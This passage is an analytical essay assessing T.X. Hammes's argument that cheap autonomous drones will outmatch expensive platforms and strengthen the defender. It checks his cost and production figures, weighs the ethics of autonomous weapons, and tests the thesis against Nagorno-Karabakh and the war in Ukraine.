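# T.X. Hammes on cheap autonomous drones and the shifting military balance

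## Who T.X. Hammes is and what he claims

T.X. Hammes, a retired US Marine Corps colonel, argues that large numbers of cheap guided weapons will eventually beat small numbers of expensive ones. The cheap weapons are mostly drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines), but also missiles and sea mines. The expensive ones are the fighters, bombers, warships and tanks on which the United States has built its military power since the 1970s. He published his first main statement of the argument in 2014, eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If he is right, attacking becomes harder, weak states and armed groups gain powers that only great powers used to have, and the United States pays more for every war it fights far from home.

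### Career and position

Hammes graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1975, served thirty years in the Marines and holds a doctorate in modern history from Oxford. According to his biography at the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), he commanded an infantry battalion, an intelligence battalion and a chemical and biological response force, took part in operations in Somalia and Iraq, and trained insurgents "in various locations".

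Hammes first wrote about insurgency. *The Sling and the Stone* (2004), the book that made his name, is about what he and others call fourth-generation warfare, in which a weaker side wins by wearing down the political will of a stronger one without having to destroy its army. His work on drones is also about how the weak beat the strong, but the weak now have better weapons as well as more patience.

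INSS, founded in 1984, is the research arm of the Pentagon's National Defense University. According to its *About* page, it conducts research and wargames for Pentagon sponsors and has a press that publishes the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Hammes joined in June 2009 and still works there. INSS's *Leadership and Staff* page lists him as Distinguished Fellow for future conflict and technology, and his publication list runs to January 2026. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to its *Hammes publishes issue brief on containerized weapons with Stimson Center* (2025).

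Hammes's argument is not Pentagon policy. His articles usually carry a notice that the views are his own, and much of what he recommends would mean cancelling or cutting purchases the Pentagon wants to make.

### The argument in three steps

The fullest early version of Hammes's argument is *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The paper argues that technologies are converging and that power is diffusing as a result, and it connects the two with a claim about battle.

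1. Technology makes guided weapons cheap and numerous. Robotics, artificial intelligence, 3D printing and new materials and explosives are all improving at once, largely for civilian customers, and their convergence has a military effect that none would have alone.
2. Numbers favour the defender in battle. An attacker has to move, movement gives a force away, and a defender with thousands of cheap weapons can afford to fire at everything that shows itself.
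3. Small states and armed groups gain, and US power projection suffers. They can threaten the ports, airfields and supply lines that an American expedition depends on.

In 2016 Hammes hedged most of these claims, writing that cheap weapons "may be able to dominate combat" and that many small ones "may simply overwhelm" a few complex ones.

A reader can accept Hammes's claim that guided weapons are getting cheap and still doubt the rest of his argument. Attackers can use cheap weapons too, so low prices alone do not show that defenders gain; that depends on his further point about movement and hiding. And a small state that threatens a port hundreds of miles away is itself attacking, so cheap long-range weapons would give it new power even if defenders had gained nothing on the battlefield.

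### "Few and exquisite" against "small, smart and many"

*The Future of Warfare* (2014) sets out the contrast between quality and quantity that runs through all of Hammes's later work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had far more tanks and aircraft than the United States, so the Pentagon built better ones, including the F-15 and F-16 fighters and the Abrams tank. Hammes thinks that was the right decision, but costs then rose faster than capabilities, and the number of weapons bought collapsed. The Air Force had planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters and stopped at 187. The Navy had planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers and got three. These are the "few and exquisite" weapons, which are superb but too expensive to lose.

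He contrasts them with expendable weapons. His military example in 2014 was the Harpy, an Israeli-designed attack drone that China carried eighteen to a truck. But he was more struck by the civilian market, where farmers were already buying drones that took off, photographed a vineyard and landed without a pilot. "Smart" in his phrase means that kind of modest autonomy, and "many" means enough drones to make up for poor quality. He wrote that if only half of a swarm works properly, it may still overwhelm an advanced defence.

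Hammes has kept the same basic contrast over the years but changed his wording. "Small, smart, and cheap" is common in the texts of 2016 and 2020, and by 2025 he had adopted "precision mass", a phrase he credits to the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

### Battleships and aircraft, 1914 to 1942

Hammes supports the argument with a historical comparison. In 1914 naval officers regarded the battleship as the weapon that decided fleet actions, and they measured a navy's strength by counting its battleships. Jutland, the one major fleet battle of the First World War, seemed to prove them right, so navies put the largest share of their investment into battleships between the wars. In Hammes's 2016 account, displacement (a ship's weight) rose from the 27,000 tons of the American New York class to the 71,660 tons of Japan's Yamato class. The largest guns went from 14 to 18 inches and doubled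 their range. Speed increased by half, armour became thicker and radar was added. Yet a battleship in 1941 did the same job as one in 1914, only better. Hammes takes this to be typical of a mature technology, in which "even massive investment leads to only incremental improvement".

At the start of the same period, naval aircraft were slow, lightly armed scouts, and one early attempt at air combat involved a grappling hook. Military aviation got little money after the war, and the British and American governments spent most of it on heavy bombers. But civilian manufacturers were competing hard and aircraft were improving fast, so modest military spending bought large gains. By 1941 carrier aircraft dominated the naval war in the Pacific, and by mid-1942 battleships served mainly as expensive platforms for anti-aircraft guns and shore bombardment. Hammes sees aircraft as that era's equivalent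 of small, smart weapons used in large numbers.

Hammes's first version of the story, in 2014, was harsher. In it, the US Navy built 18 battleships between the wars and only eight carriers, three of them converted from other ships. He wondered how the first year of the war would have gone if half the battleship money of the 1930s had been spent on aviation. By 2016 he had qualified this considerably. The shift from battleships to carriers took almost twenty years, so "the early investment in battleships was correct". In this version, the navies' mistake was failing to see when aircraft had overtaken the battle line.

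Some of Hammes's details are imprecise. The jump from 27,000 to 71,660 tons compares an American ship with a Japanese one. The 2014 article gives 48,500 tons for the American Iowa class, a rise of about 80 per cent, which Hammes calls more than doubling. He also leaves out the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which stopped nearly all new battleship construction until the mid-1930s, so navies were not simply building what they thought best. None of this undermines his main point that the battleship, which most admirals trusted in 1914, no longer decided battles in 1942.

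The comparison shows that, in one case, a dominant weapon kept improving and kept its budget while a neglected rival passed it. A general who says that today's best weapons are still getting better therefore hasn't answered Hammes's argument. But the comparison doesn't show whether drones are now where naval aircraft were in 1941 or in 1920. It also doesn't rule out that drones will be countered, as torpedo boats were. In the 1880s a school of French naval officers expected these small, cheap boats to finish off the battleship, and navies responded with quick-firing guns and the destroyer.

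The battleship example also supports only part of Hammes's argument. The aircraft carrier replaced the battleship and was one of the largest and most expensive ships afloat, so the example is better evidence that new technologies overtake mature ones than that cheap weapons beat expensive ones. Carrier aircraft also served mainly to attack at long range, as the United States did across the Pacific. Hammes therefore has to rely on a different precedent, the trench warfare of the First World War, for his claim that defenders will gain.

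His qualification about timing leaves open how a defence ministry would know that the moment had come. In 2014 Hammes proposed hedging, since nobody can predict the future with certainty. He suggested buying six or seven hundred F-35 fighters instead of more than 2,400, keeping the existing carriers, and trying out cheap systems alongside them. His newest major statement, *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out* (2025), no longer treats the timing as uncertain. He writes that the changes are happening now and that "this is not a theory or a prediction". He now explains the fall of the battleship by the greater range of newer, cheaper weapons, and he counts the carrier, which won in 1942, among the exquisite platforms that missiles and drones outrange.

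### The main texts

Hammes has repeated and revised the argument in many places, and the differences between versions matter when it comes to testing it. The principal ones are these:

- July 2014, in the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks*: Hammes sets "small, many, smart" against "few and exquisite" and asks the Pentagon to rethink what it buys.
- January 2016, Cato Policy Analysis 786: Hammes gives the whole argument from technology to strategy. A short version for the trade press, Hammes's *Technology Converges, Power Diffuses* (2016), followed in February and lists four effects on the United States.
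- March 2016, *Joint Force Quarterly* 81: Hammes's *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (2016) takes the case to a military readership and adds that medium and small powers face hazards as well as opportunities, depending on the paths they choose.
- November 2020, in the INSS volume *Strategic Assessment 2020*: Hammes's *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020) applies the argument to war between great powers and announces "an era of mass precision".
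- October 2021, *Joint Force Quarterly* 103: Hammes's *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) works out the case for the defender on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum.
- April 2023, for the Atlantic Council: Hammes's *Game-changers* (2023) finds powerful new advantages for defenders in the first year of the war in Ukraine. Two companies, Maxar Technologies and SAIC, sponsored the brief, which recommends engaging the commercial sector as a key source of technology.
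- January 2025, in *Review Athena*, a journal of the Greek national defence college: Hammes's *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* (2025) looks at what has and has not changed in Ukraine. A chapter with nearly the same title, Hammes's *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense*, in the collection *Beyond Ukraine*, puts the thesis as a question.
- November 2025, for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank: Hammes argues that American industry cannot build enough of the current platforms for a war with China at any price, and that weapons hidden in ordinary shipping containers could fill the gap.

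His confidence has not risen steadily. In January 2025 he wrote in a *Review Athena* abstract that the truth lay "somewhere between the two extremes" of offensive and defensive dominance. Ten months later, in the Stimson paper, he described defence in Ukraine as so dominant that neither side could attack effectively. The Stimson paper advocates a purchasing programme, which may explain some of the difference.

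### First reception

The Cato paper reached the general press within weeks. In *Drones, 3D Printing, and A.I. Will All Create Deadly New Challenges* (*Popular Mechanics*, 2016), Mizokami called the overall picture "grim" and imagined a five-pound quadcopter keeping a 70-ton Abrams tank off the battlefield. He also reported that Hammes saw 3D printing as the linchpin, which is not quite what the paper says. Hammes expected a great deal from printing, but he wrote that artificial intelligence was what made the convergence "such a dangerous threat", because a drone that needs no operator can fly in very large numbers and is unaffected by jamming. Someone who read only the press version could think his argument depended entirely on 3D printing.

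Ulrike Franke, who studies military drones, reviewed their use by irregular groups in *War on the Rocks* in October 2016 and concluded that they were unlikely to change the fight fundamentally in the short term. Hammes replied in *The Democratization of Airpower* (2016), which opens by calling her conclusion perhaps too optimistic. They disagreed mostly about how quickly that change would come. Hammes conceded that insurgents had not been particularly good at using cutting-edge technology, but he worried that drones were about to become ordinary.

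In the Atlantic Council interview *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), Hammes recalled that the idea had "little traction" with senior officers in 2016, while younger field-grade officers (majors to colonels) "got it". He blames an "iron triangle" of defence contractors, the Pentagon and Congress, each with an interest in keeping current weapons going as long as possible. His examples are the F-35, whose production is spread over forty-five states, and the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the Navy tried to retire early to pay for newer strike weapons until Congress overruled it. He also says that officers as a group are conservative.

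The triangle plausibly explains why budgets move slowly, and the *Truman* case fits it well. It is a weaker explanation of why people disagreed with Hammes. A general in 2016 could doubt that drone swarms were close without having ties to a contractor, and Franke's doubts had nothing to do with procurement. The recollection is also Hammes's own, and he gave it after the war in Ukraine had made the sceptics look slow.

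Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed how people read Hammes. Soon afterward, a newspaper columnist wrote in *Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance* that analysts would have been less surprised by Russia's setbacks if they had read Hammes's October 2021 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, and that the article's title "now looks prescient".

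## Cheap production, autonomy and the return of numbers

Hammes received praise in 2022 for his views on defence, which depend on an earlier claim about supply. A defender can fire at everything that moves only if guided weapons are cheap enough to waste. In 2016 Hammes argued that they soon would be, mostly for reasons from outside the defence industry.

### From civilian technology to mass

3D printing builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hammes described a UPS plant where a hundred printers ran around the clock with one operator per shift, and orders shipped the same day. In principle, a plant like that can switch from making brackets to making drone bodies by loading a different file, so a country without an aircraft industry could still produce aircraft.

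Hammes expected small satellites to supply the information, with private firms selling pictures of any port or airfield several times a day to anyone with a credit card. This prediction came true. By December 2022, according to his 2023 brief, roughly forty commercial satellites were passing over Ukraine each day. He also expected cheap communications from Loon, Google's plan to provide internet service from balloons in the stratosphere, but the project failed and Google's parent company closed it in 2021. Ukraine instead got cheap communications from Starlink, a network of more than three thousand small satellites by early 2023.

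Hammes expected better materials and batteries to make drones lighter and extend their range. He also counted on nanoexplosives, which use extremely fine particles and, he wrote, were twice as powerful as ordinary explosives by 2002. He admitted that secrecy made later progress hard to judge. There is still little public evidence of nanoexplosives on the battlefield, so this part of his forecast does not seem to have come true so far. Small drones became dangerous without them, and those he described in Ukraine in 2023 were dropping modified grenades and existing anti-armour weapons.

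The last ingredient was AI, which drones needed to navigate and recognise targets. Satellite navigation fails indoors, among tall buildings and wherever an enemy jams it, but cheap farm drones could already steer by cameras and motion sensors. Hammes noted in the Cato paper that one hobby-drone maker sold software for $20 that let its drone fly itself. He also wrote that software could identify an aircraft or a fuel truck, and concluded that the AI for many autonomous missions already existed. That was true for large, distinctive objects in the open, but finding a camouflaged vehicle in a wood is much harder.

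In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, the US Army colonel Erik Davis (2025) explains more simply that drones became cheap because the price and weight of computing and sensors collapsed, largely thanks to consumer electronics. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what the Army's portable set cost in 1980, and a smartphone can hold more than 25 sensors. Davis expects demand for drones to grow as they get cheaper, citing Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient engines raised the demand for coal because people found more uses for cheaper power. His account supports Hammes's idea of convergence, though printing plays only a small part in it.

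### Ten thousand drones a day

Hammes's best-known estimate is that a small factory with 100 printers could make 10,000 drones a day. He based it on a drone that researchers at the University of Virginia printed in one day, which cost $2,500 with an Android phone to guide it. At that rate, 100 printers would make 100 drones a day, and new printing methods promised to be 100 times faster.

The multiplication is correct but covers only the printed parts. Each drone also needs a motor, batteries and a phone, and someone has to assemble and test it. At 10,000 a day, a finished drone has to leave the line about every nine seconds. If assembly and testing took one hour of labour per drone, the factory would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. The drones would cost $25 million a day, or about $9 billion a year, which a large state can afford but an insurgent group can't. Hammes mentions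 a simpler English design whose body cost about $9, which suggests that most of a drone's cost is not in the body.

Hammes anticipated some of this. He wrote that once printing was fast, assembly and shipping would become the limit, and he proposed industrial robots for both. The next limit would be preparing thousands of drones for launch. He thought an army could manage that, and cited China's truckload of Harpy drones, which needed a crew of two. But robots able to assemble 10,000 drones a day are a large investment, and a plant that has them is much more like an ordinary factory than a room full of printers.

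Hammes also became less careful about printing speed over time. In the Cato paper he said it was uncertain how long industry would take to achieve the hundredfold gain. In 2023 he repeated the estimate by quoting his own 2021 commentary, which said "today's" printers were already more than a hundred times faster. He now gave the original printing time as about 28 hours. At exactly a hundred times that speed, a hundred printers would make about 8,600 drones a day, so his estimate requires printers that are faster still. He cited no factory that had come close to the estimated output.

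The estimate was a poor forecast of how drones would be made but a better guess about how many, as Ukraine later showed.

### Why autonomy matters most

Hammes ranked AI above 3D printing because it lets a drone fly without a pilot or a radio link that an enemy can jam. Flying a thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes roughly a thousand trained people. Without autonomy, an army could stockpile cheap drones and still be unable to launch most of them together.

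Hammes drew evidence on jamming from the early fighting in Ukraine, where analysts attributed most Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare once the front had stabilised in the east. He conceded in 2023 that most drones still used satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam even when there is no pilot's signal to attack. To be as hard to jam as he hoped, a drone must therefore navigate without satellites as well as find its own target.

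His point about manpower also needs qualifying. Davis argues that more drones currently require more people, because somebody has to load them, repair them and update their software. Autonomy reduces the need for pilots but does much less to reduce the rest of the crew.

Hammes has not been consistent about what to call these weapons. In an April 2023 footnote he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "simply do not and cannot exist", because people will always design them, program them and set the rules before launch. He preferred "semiautonomous", even for a weapon that finds and attacks its targets without further human input. That November he defended such weapons in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, writing that fully autonomous weapons had been in the American inventory since at least 1979. His view of the weapons themselves had not changed, since in both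 texts a human sets the conditions and the weapon does the rest. But a reader who saw only the footnote might think there was no need to debate fully autonomous weapons.

### The moral argument

In the November article, Hammes defends autonomy mostly on grounds of necessity. He accepts that it was right to refuse autonomy in the American campaigns that hunted individuals, where analysts had days or weeks and commanders could consult lawyers. He argues that Ukraine is different because both sides use hundreds of drones at a time and jam each other's signals. In his view, an army that insists on a human pilot for each drone will lose people and perhaps the war, and he finds it hard to imagine anything less ethical than sending citizens to fight without the weapons to win.

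Hammes also answers the usual objections to autonomous weapons. He says that the operator who activates the weapon and the commander who orders the attack remain responsible, as they do now. He doubts that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity more than being killed by a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier. He also cites precedents, especially the Captor, an American sea mine that waits on the bottom and releases a torpedo when its sensors detect a suitable submarine.

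Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject very similar arguments from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who, like Hammes, relies on the human programmer and on the Captor mine. They answer that setting targeting rules in advance, when nobody can know exactly which targets the weapon will attack, is not the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment. They also think the mine is a bad comparison, because the new systems use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics.

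They seem right about the mine. Very little in deep water resembles a submarine, while a drone over a village has to tell soldiers from farmers, and Hammes himself called land the most complex combat environment. His point about responsibility is stronger. Commanders already answer for artillery fire when they can't foresee exactly who its victims will be. But the less predictable the weapon, the less it means to hold them responsible for the result.

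Part of the dispute is about facts. Schwarz and Renic complain that advocates take accuracy figures from commercial products, including a scanner for shopping malls and hotels, and apply them to war. Better testing could address that complaint, but two other objections would remain. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the laws of war better than people do. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz worry that making killing systematic leads to more of it.

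Hammes's argument is weakest on treaties. He writes that past bans only briefly slowed the adoption of effective weapons, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But the halt in battleship building that followed lasted more than a decade, and a pause of that length would matter a great deal for autonomous drones.

### One F-35 or hundreds of drones

If autonomy lets an army field more weapons, the next question is how many cheap ones it gives up for each expensive one. In the 2024 Atlantic Council interview, Hammes compared the F-35 fighter, at nearly $140 million, with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that costs roughly $4 million. He gave the F-35 a life of 8,000 flying hours at $30,000 an hour and said that operating and maintaining one could exceed $360 million. Those figures multiply to $240 million, and reaching $360 million would require a cost of $45,000 an hour.

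He then adjusted for readiness. Only 28 per cent of F-35s were fully ready for all their missions, so he estimated that the United States needed nearly four to be sure of having one ready, at a cost of $1.4 billion. This figure is too high. Low readiness justifies multiplying the purchase price but not the lifetime cost of flying, because an aircraft under repair isn't adding flying hours, and four aircraft that each fly 8,000 hours deliver 32,000 hours in total.

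| Way of counting one F-35 | Cost | XQ-58As for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $140 million | 35 |
| Lifetime flying, recalculated | $240 million | 60 |
| Lifetime flying, Hammes's figure | $360 million | 90 |
| Hammes's figure for one fully ready F-35 | $1.4 billion | 350 |

Only the first row compares the same type of cost for both aircraft. The other three compare the F-35's running costs with the XQ-58A's purchase price, leaving out the drone's fuel, spare parts and ground crew. Hammes also omits some F-35 costs, including pilot training and the defence of large air bases, so a full accounting might shift the ratio partly back in his favour.

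The two aircraft also do different jobs. Hammes says that a drone of this kind does about the same job as some of the missiles an F-35 fires, and he prices one such missile at $3 million. An XQ-58A that flies only once therefore costs slightly more than the missile. It is better value if it returns and flies again, but its running costs must then be included. Even so, a ratio of thirty-five to one is large enough to support Hammes's argument without the larger ratios he gives.

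### What numbers are worth

Whether thirty-five drones are worth more than one fighter depends on how much fighting power numbers add. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed an answer during the First World War. Suppose that two forces with A and B units shoot at each other, and that their units kill at rates a and b respectively. Then A falls at the rate bB, B falls at the rate aA, and aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If the kill rate measures a unit's quality, the side with the larger product of quality and number squared wins.

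A force of 100 excellent units, each a hundred times as effective as a cheap one, has a strength of 100 × 100², or one million. A thousand cheap units have a strength of 1 × 1,000², also one million, so ten times the numbers offset a hundredfold difference in quality. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets. By the same rule, an F-35 facing thirty-five drones would have to be 1,225 times as effective as each drone to match them.

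That result is questionable because Lanchester's model assumes that every unit can see and reach every enemy, fires continuously, and switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last. The first assumption doesn't hold if an F-35 can fire from beyond the drones' range, and the second doesn't hold for one-way attack drones, which can each attack only once.

Davis applies Lanchester's law to drone warfare only once a force has suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors and can safely concentrate for an assault. He treats drones themselves as salvo weapons, like missiles, for which he uses equations by the American naval officer Wayne Hughes. The damage from a salvo depends on how many weapons arrive together and how many the target can stop. A defence that can stop fifty drones at once takes no hits from forty, but up to ten from sixty. Until a force can safely concentrate, Hughes's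 equations favour spreading out.

This is closer to what Hammes means by overwhelming a few complex weapons. It also makes his case more conditional, because extra drones add very little until enough arrive together to exceed what the defence can handle.

### Production in Ukraine and Russia

In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million with foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The current output is about 27,000 a day, nearly three times that of Hammes's imaginary factory.

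The figure is uncertain. A month earlier, Zelensky had forecast 10 million for all of 2026, Костенко (2026) reported in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. In early June a senior defence official was still describing four million a year as far too few, according to Korshak (2026) in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*. Officials may be mixing capacity, orders and deliveries. But even the lowest of these counts, four million a year, is about 11,000 a day, which is enough to support Hammes's number.

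Most of these are small drones for use near the front. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia also mass-produces drones. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024.

Printing did not make this possible. In 2023 Hammes himself reported that the vast majority of Ukraine's drones were commercial products that volunteers had bought and assembled. Workshops do print frames and spare parts, but people still assemble many drones by hand, and the motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards have come largely from China. Hammes was surprised to learn that Ukrainian carpenters were building long-range drones out of wood, a good example of cheap production without printing.

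Hammes expected 3D printing to free small producers from big industrial suppliers. Instead, Chinese parts gave China influence over both armies' drone supply, and Beijing tightened its export controls on drones and their parts in 2023 and 2024. Davis asks what will happen if China decides to mass-produce military drones for itself.

To explain why armies want so many drones, Hammes calculates that for the price of one American Javelin anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones, which a pilot flies by watching the view from an onboard camera. If only one in ten succeeds, that is still thirteen hits. The calculation leaves out the pilots' time and the Javelin's own misses, but the difference is large enough that including them would not change the conclusion.

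### Jamming, cables and autonomy by late 2026

Drone losses are very high. The British defence institute RUSI found in 2022 that quadcopters in Ukraine survived an average of three missions and fixed-wing drones six. Jamming caused many of the losses, and each side kept changing its frequencies and equipment in response. Davis writes that they often did so in less than twelve weeks.

Hammes expected autonomy to solve the problems of jamming and manpower. Both armies also found a cruder solution to jamming, a drone that unreels a thin fibre-optic cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so there is no radio signal to jam. It also limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot, so the manpower problem remains.

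Autonomy has spread too, but unevenly. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI was helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator. A Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that the software could detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot might miss, and draw a box around it. The article's title, which means "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", suggests more autonomy than the soldier described.

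Russia is moving in the same direction. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) includes Russia's V2U attack drone in that race, and Ukrainian military intelligence has said that the V2U can search for and choose targets itself. Ukraine also has a strong reason to hurry. It is short of soldiers and, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026), relies more and more on machines to hold its front line.

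So mass came before full autonomy, which is not the order Hammes's argument would suggest. This is probably because a pilot can fly one drone after another. By late 2023, on Hammes's figures, Ukraine had trained 10,000 drone pilots and ordered 200,000 drones for the year, or twenty for each pilot. An army can use up millions of drones this way without ever having more than a few thousand in the air. But it can't easily send ten thousand at once, and Hammes is still right that this requires autonomy. Such autonomy may not be far off. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

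## Why the defender would gain, and what Ukraine shows

In his October 2021 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hammes explains why defenders should gain more than attackers from cheap weapons. He calls offence dominant when defending in a battle takes much greater resources than attacking, and defence dominant when the reverse is true. By this definition, a dominant defence can still lose ground to an attacker who is willing to commit enough resources.

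### The argument from movement

Hammes builds his case in steps:

1. Attackers who want to take ground have to move, and moving troops and vehicles give off signs that sensors can detect, such as heat and radio signals.
2. Satellites, drones and ground sensors pick up those signs, and software helps commanders act on them quickly.
3. Long-range weapons let defenders concentrate fire without concentrating troops. Launchers scattered over a wide area can all hit the same bridge, and the attackers may have no other way across.
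4. Defenders can stay still in prepared positions and watch through sensors that emit nothing. They don't reveal themselves until they fire, and with remotely operated weapons they could be some distance away even then.

Hammes thought it reasonable to expect defenders to launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions against each attacking brigade. These are attack drones that can wait over an area before they strike.

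He compares this with the period from the late American Civil War to the last year of the First World War, when armies could quickly see and hit any unit that moved above ground. New German tactics began to restore movement in 1918, and tanks and aircraft completed the change. In his view, attackers have generally had the upper hand in conventional battles since then. He doesn't think technology alone causes such shifts. For example, cannon ended the age of castles only once states could afford to make and supply them. He also limits the argument to wars between major powers, and he distinguishes dominance from the temporary advantage of striking first, which attackers often lose when they run out of strength before reaching their goal.

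The fourth step is the least secure. Defenders also have to bring up food, ammunition and fresh troops, and evacuate their wounded. *Innovation and Adaptation*, a study by Bolton and Nagl (2026) for the US Army War College, reports that casualty evacuation times in Ukraine have more than doubled. Drones that search for long enough can also find soldiers who stay still. Cheap surveillance therefore hurts both sides, but the defender has an advantage because it has to move less.

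### Verdicts for six domains

Hammes applies the argument to six "domains" of war, with some exceptions.

| Domain | Hammes's verdict in 2021 | Exceptions and doubts he allows |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defence, for the reasons above | A modern attacker can still beat an outdated defender |
| Sea | Defence near land, where missiles are easier to hide and cheaper to field than on ships | Attack has the advantage far from shore and in the deep ocean, and drones can mine enemy ports |
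| Air | Defence, because aircraft need bases that missiles can reach, and because laser weapons on the ground can use the power grid | Lasers and microwave weapons still face many technical problems |
| Space | Defence, because many small satellites are harder to destroy than a few large ones | The GPS navigation satellites remain vulnerable until the United States can quickly replace what they do |
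| Cyberspace | Attack is weaker than officials assume, because it is expensive to sustain and hard to time | Experts disagree, and missiles could destroy cables and data centres |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Probably defence, because defenders can communicate by cable and power their jammers from the grid | Pulse weapons could disable unprotected electronics |

The verdict on air is odd because missiles that hit a distant air base may help a country defend its own skies, but firing them is still an attack. The verdict on space is also open to dispute. War on the Rocks' *American Defense Priorities After Ukraine*, from late 2022, says attackers have the advantage there because satellites are fragile and easy to track.

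### Defence and the risk of war

Hammes hopes that stronger defence will make war less likely. He cites Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, who argued that leaders go to war more readily when conquest looks easy and gave ten reasons. Hammes adds that the United States would benefit in particular, since it and its allies would only have to hold territory, while China and Russia would have to cross borders and seize it.

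But Van Evera's argument depends on how easy conquest looks to the leaders considering it. Russia invaded Ukraine four months after Hammes's article appeared, and Bolton and Nagl list a wrong assessment of Ukraine's strength among the main causes. An advantage for defenders can't deter a government that doesn't believe in it. Hammes similarly fears that overestimating the advantage of striking first in space and cyberspace could push leaders to escalate.

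### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

The hardest case for Hammes's argument that drones favour the defender came a year before his article, when an attacker used them successfully. In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces that held Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region within Azerbaijan's recognised borders, and won in 44 days. In his 2023 brief, Hammes cites a count of 743 pieces of destroyed Armenian equipment. Drones destroyed at least 563 of them, or about 76 per cent. Other weapons destroyed 39, and the cause of the remaining 141 losses is unknown.

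In 2021 Hammes wrote that offence can remain dominant if the attacker adopts modern weapons and concepts while the defender relies on twentieth-century ones.

The facts largely support that description of Armenia. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that most of Armenia's air-defence missiles dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Some could not track small targets, and the systems shared little data. Azerbaijan flew old Antonov biplanes without pilots as bait, and Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars. Armenia later fielded better jammers and missiles, and Azerbaijan's drones became less effective, but the new equipment came too late and there was too little of it. Azerbaijan was also spending more than three times as much as Armenia on defence.

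Drones also did not win the war alone. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days to reach the town of Shusha, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops there in fog that kept the drones away. In *The Tank Is Not Obsolete*, the analyst Rob Lee (2022) points out that Azerbaijan broke through in the flatter south, where it could use its tanks.

Hammes's reply could make his thesis impossible to test, because he could blame every successful attack on an outdated defender and count every failed attack as evidence for the thesis. To avoid this, he needs to say in advance what a modern defence consists of. His 2021 article does so only loosely, but his 2023 brief names three capabilities. A war is a fair test only if the defender has all three, and Armenia didn't in 2020.

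Calcara and colleagues name Hammes among the writers they dispute and are often read as his opponents. They reject his claims about small states and expensive weapons, but they are closer to him on attack and defence, since they deny that drones favour the attacker. They studied large drones of more than 600 kilograms, which jammers and air-defence missiles can stop, so their evidence is of little use for judging the small, cheap drones later used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine.

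### Hammes's reading of Ukraine

Hammes estimated in April 2023 that more than 90 per cent of both armies' equipment at the start of the war had been designed in the twentieth century. So he looked for signs of change in the small modern part, much as an observer in 1918 could have learned more from a few tanks than from the mass of infantry. He identified three "game-changers":

- Connected command: Ukrainian programmers linked satellite internet, drones, official intelligence and reports from citizens' phones. Their Delta system shows commanders a live map, and a separate "Uber for artillery" lets gunners see a target and decide at once whether to fire.
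- Pervasive surveillance: besides commercial satellites, Ukraine had as many as 500 drones in the air for a fairly standard operation.
- Massed precise fire: small units with guided missiles, accurate artillery and drones could do heavy damage without hauling huge amounts of ammunition.

Hammes concluded that attackers now faced much heavier losses, though attacking was not necessarily impossible. He also thought the air war fitted his argument, because neither side often tried to fly crewed aircraft across the other's air defences.

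Elbit Systems of America, whose Israeli parent company makes drones and loitering munitions, sponsored the brief along with Maxar and SAIC. Hammes also thanks a senior director at Maxar for comments on the draft. All three companies could profit from his advice to buy more surveillance and cheap guided weapons. That's a reason to check the brief's evidence against evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the brief wrong.

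### Russia's lost tanks

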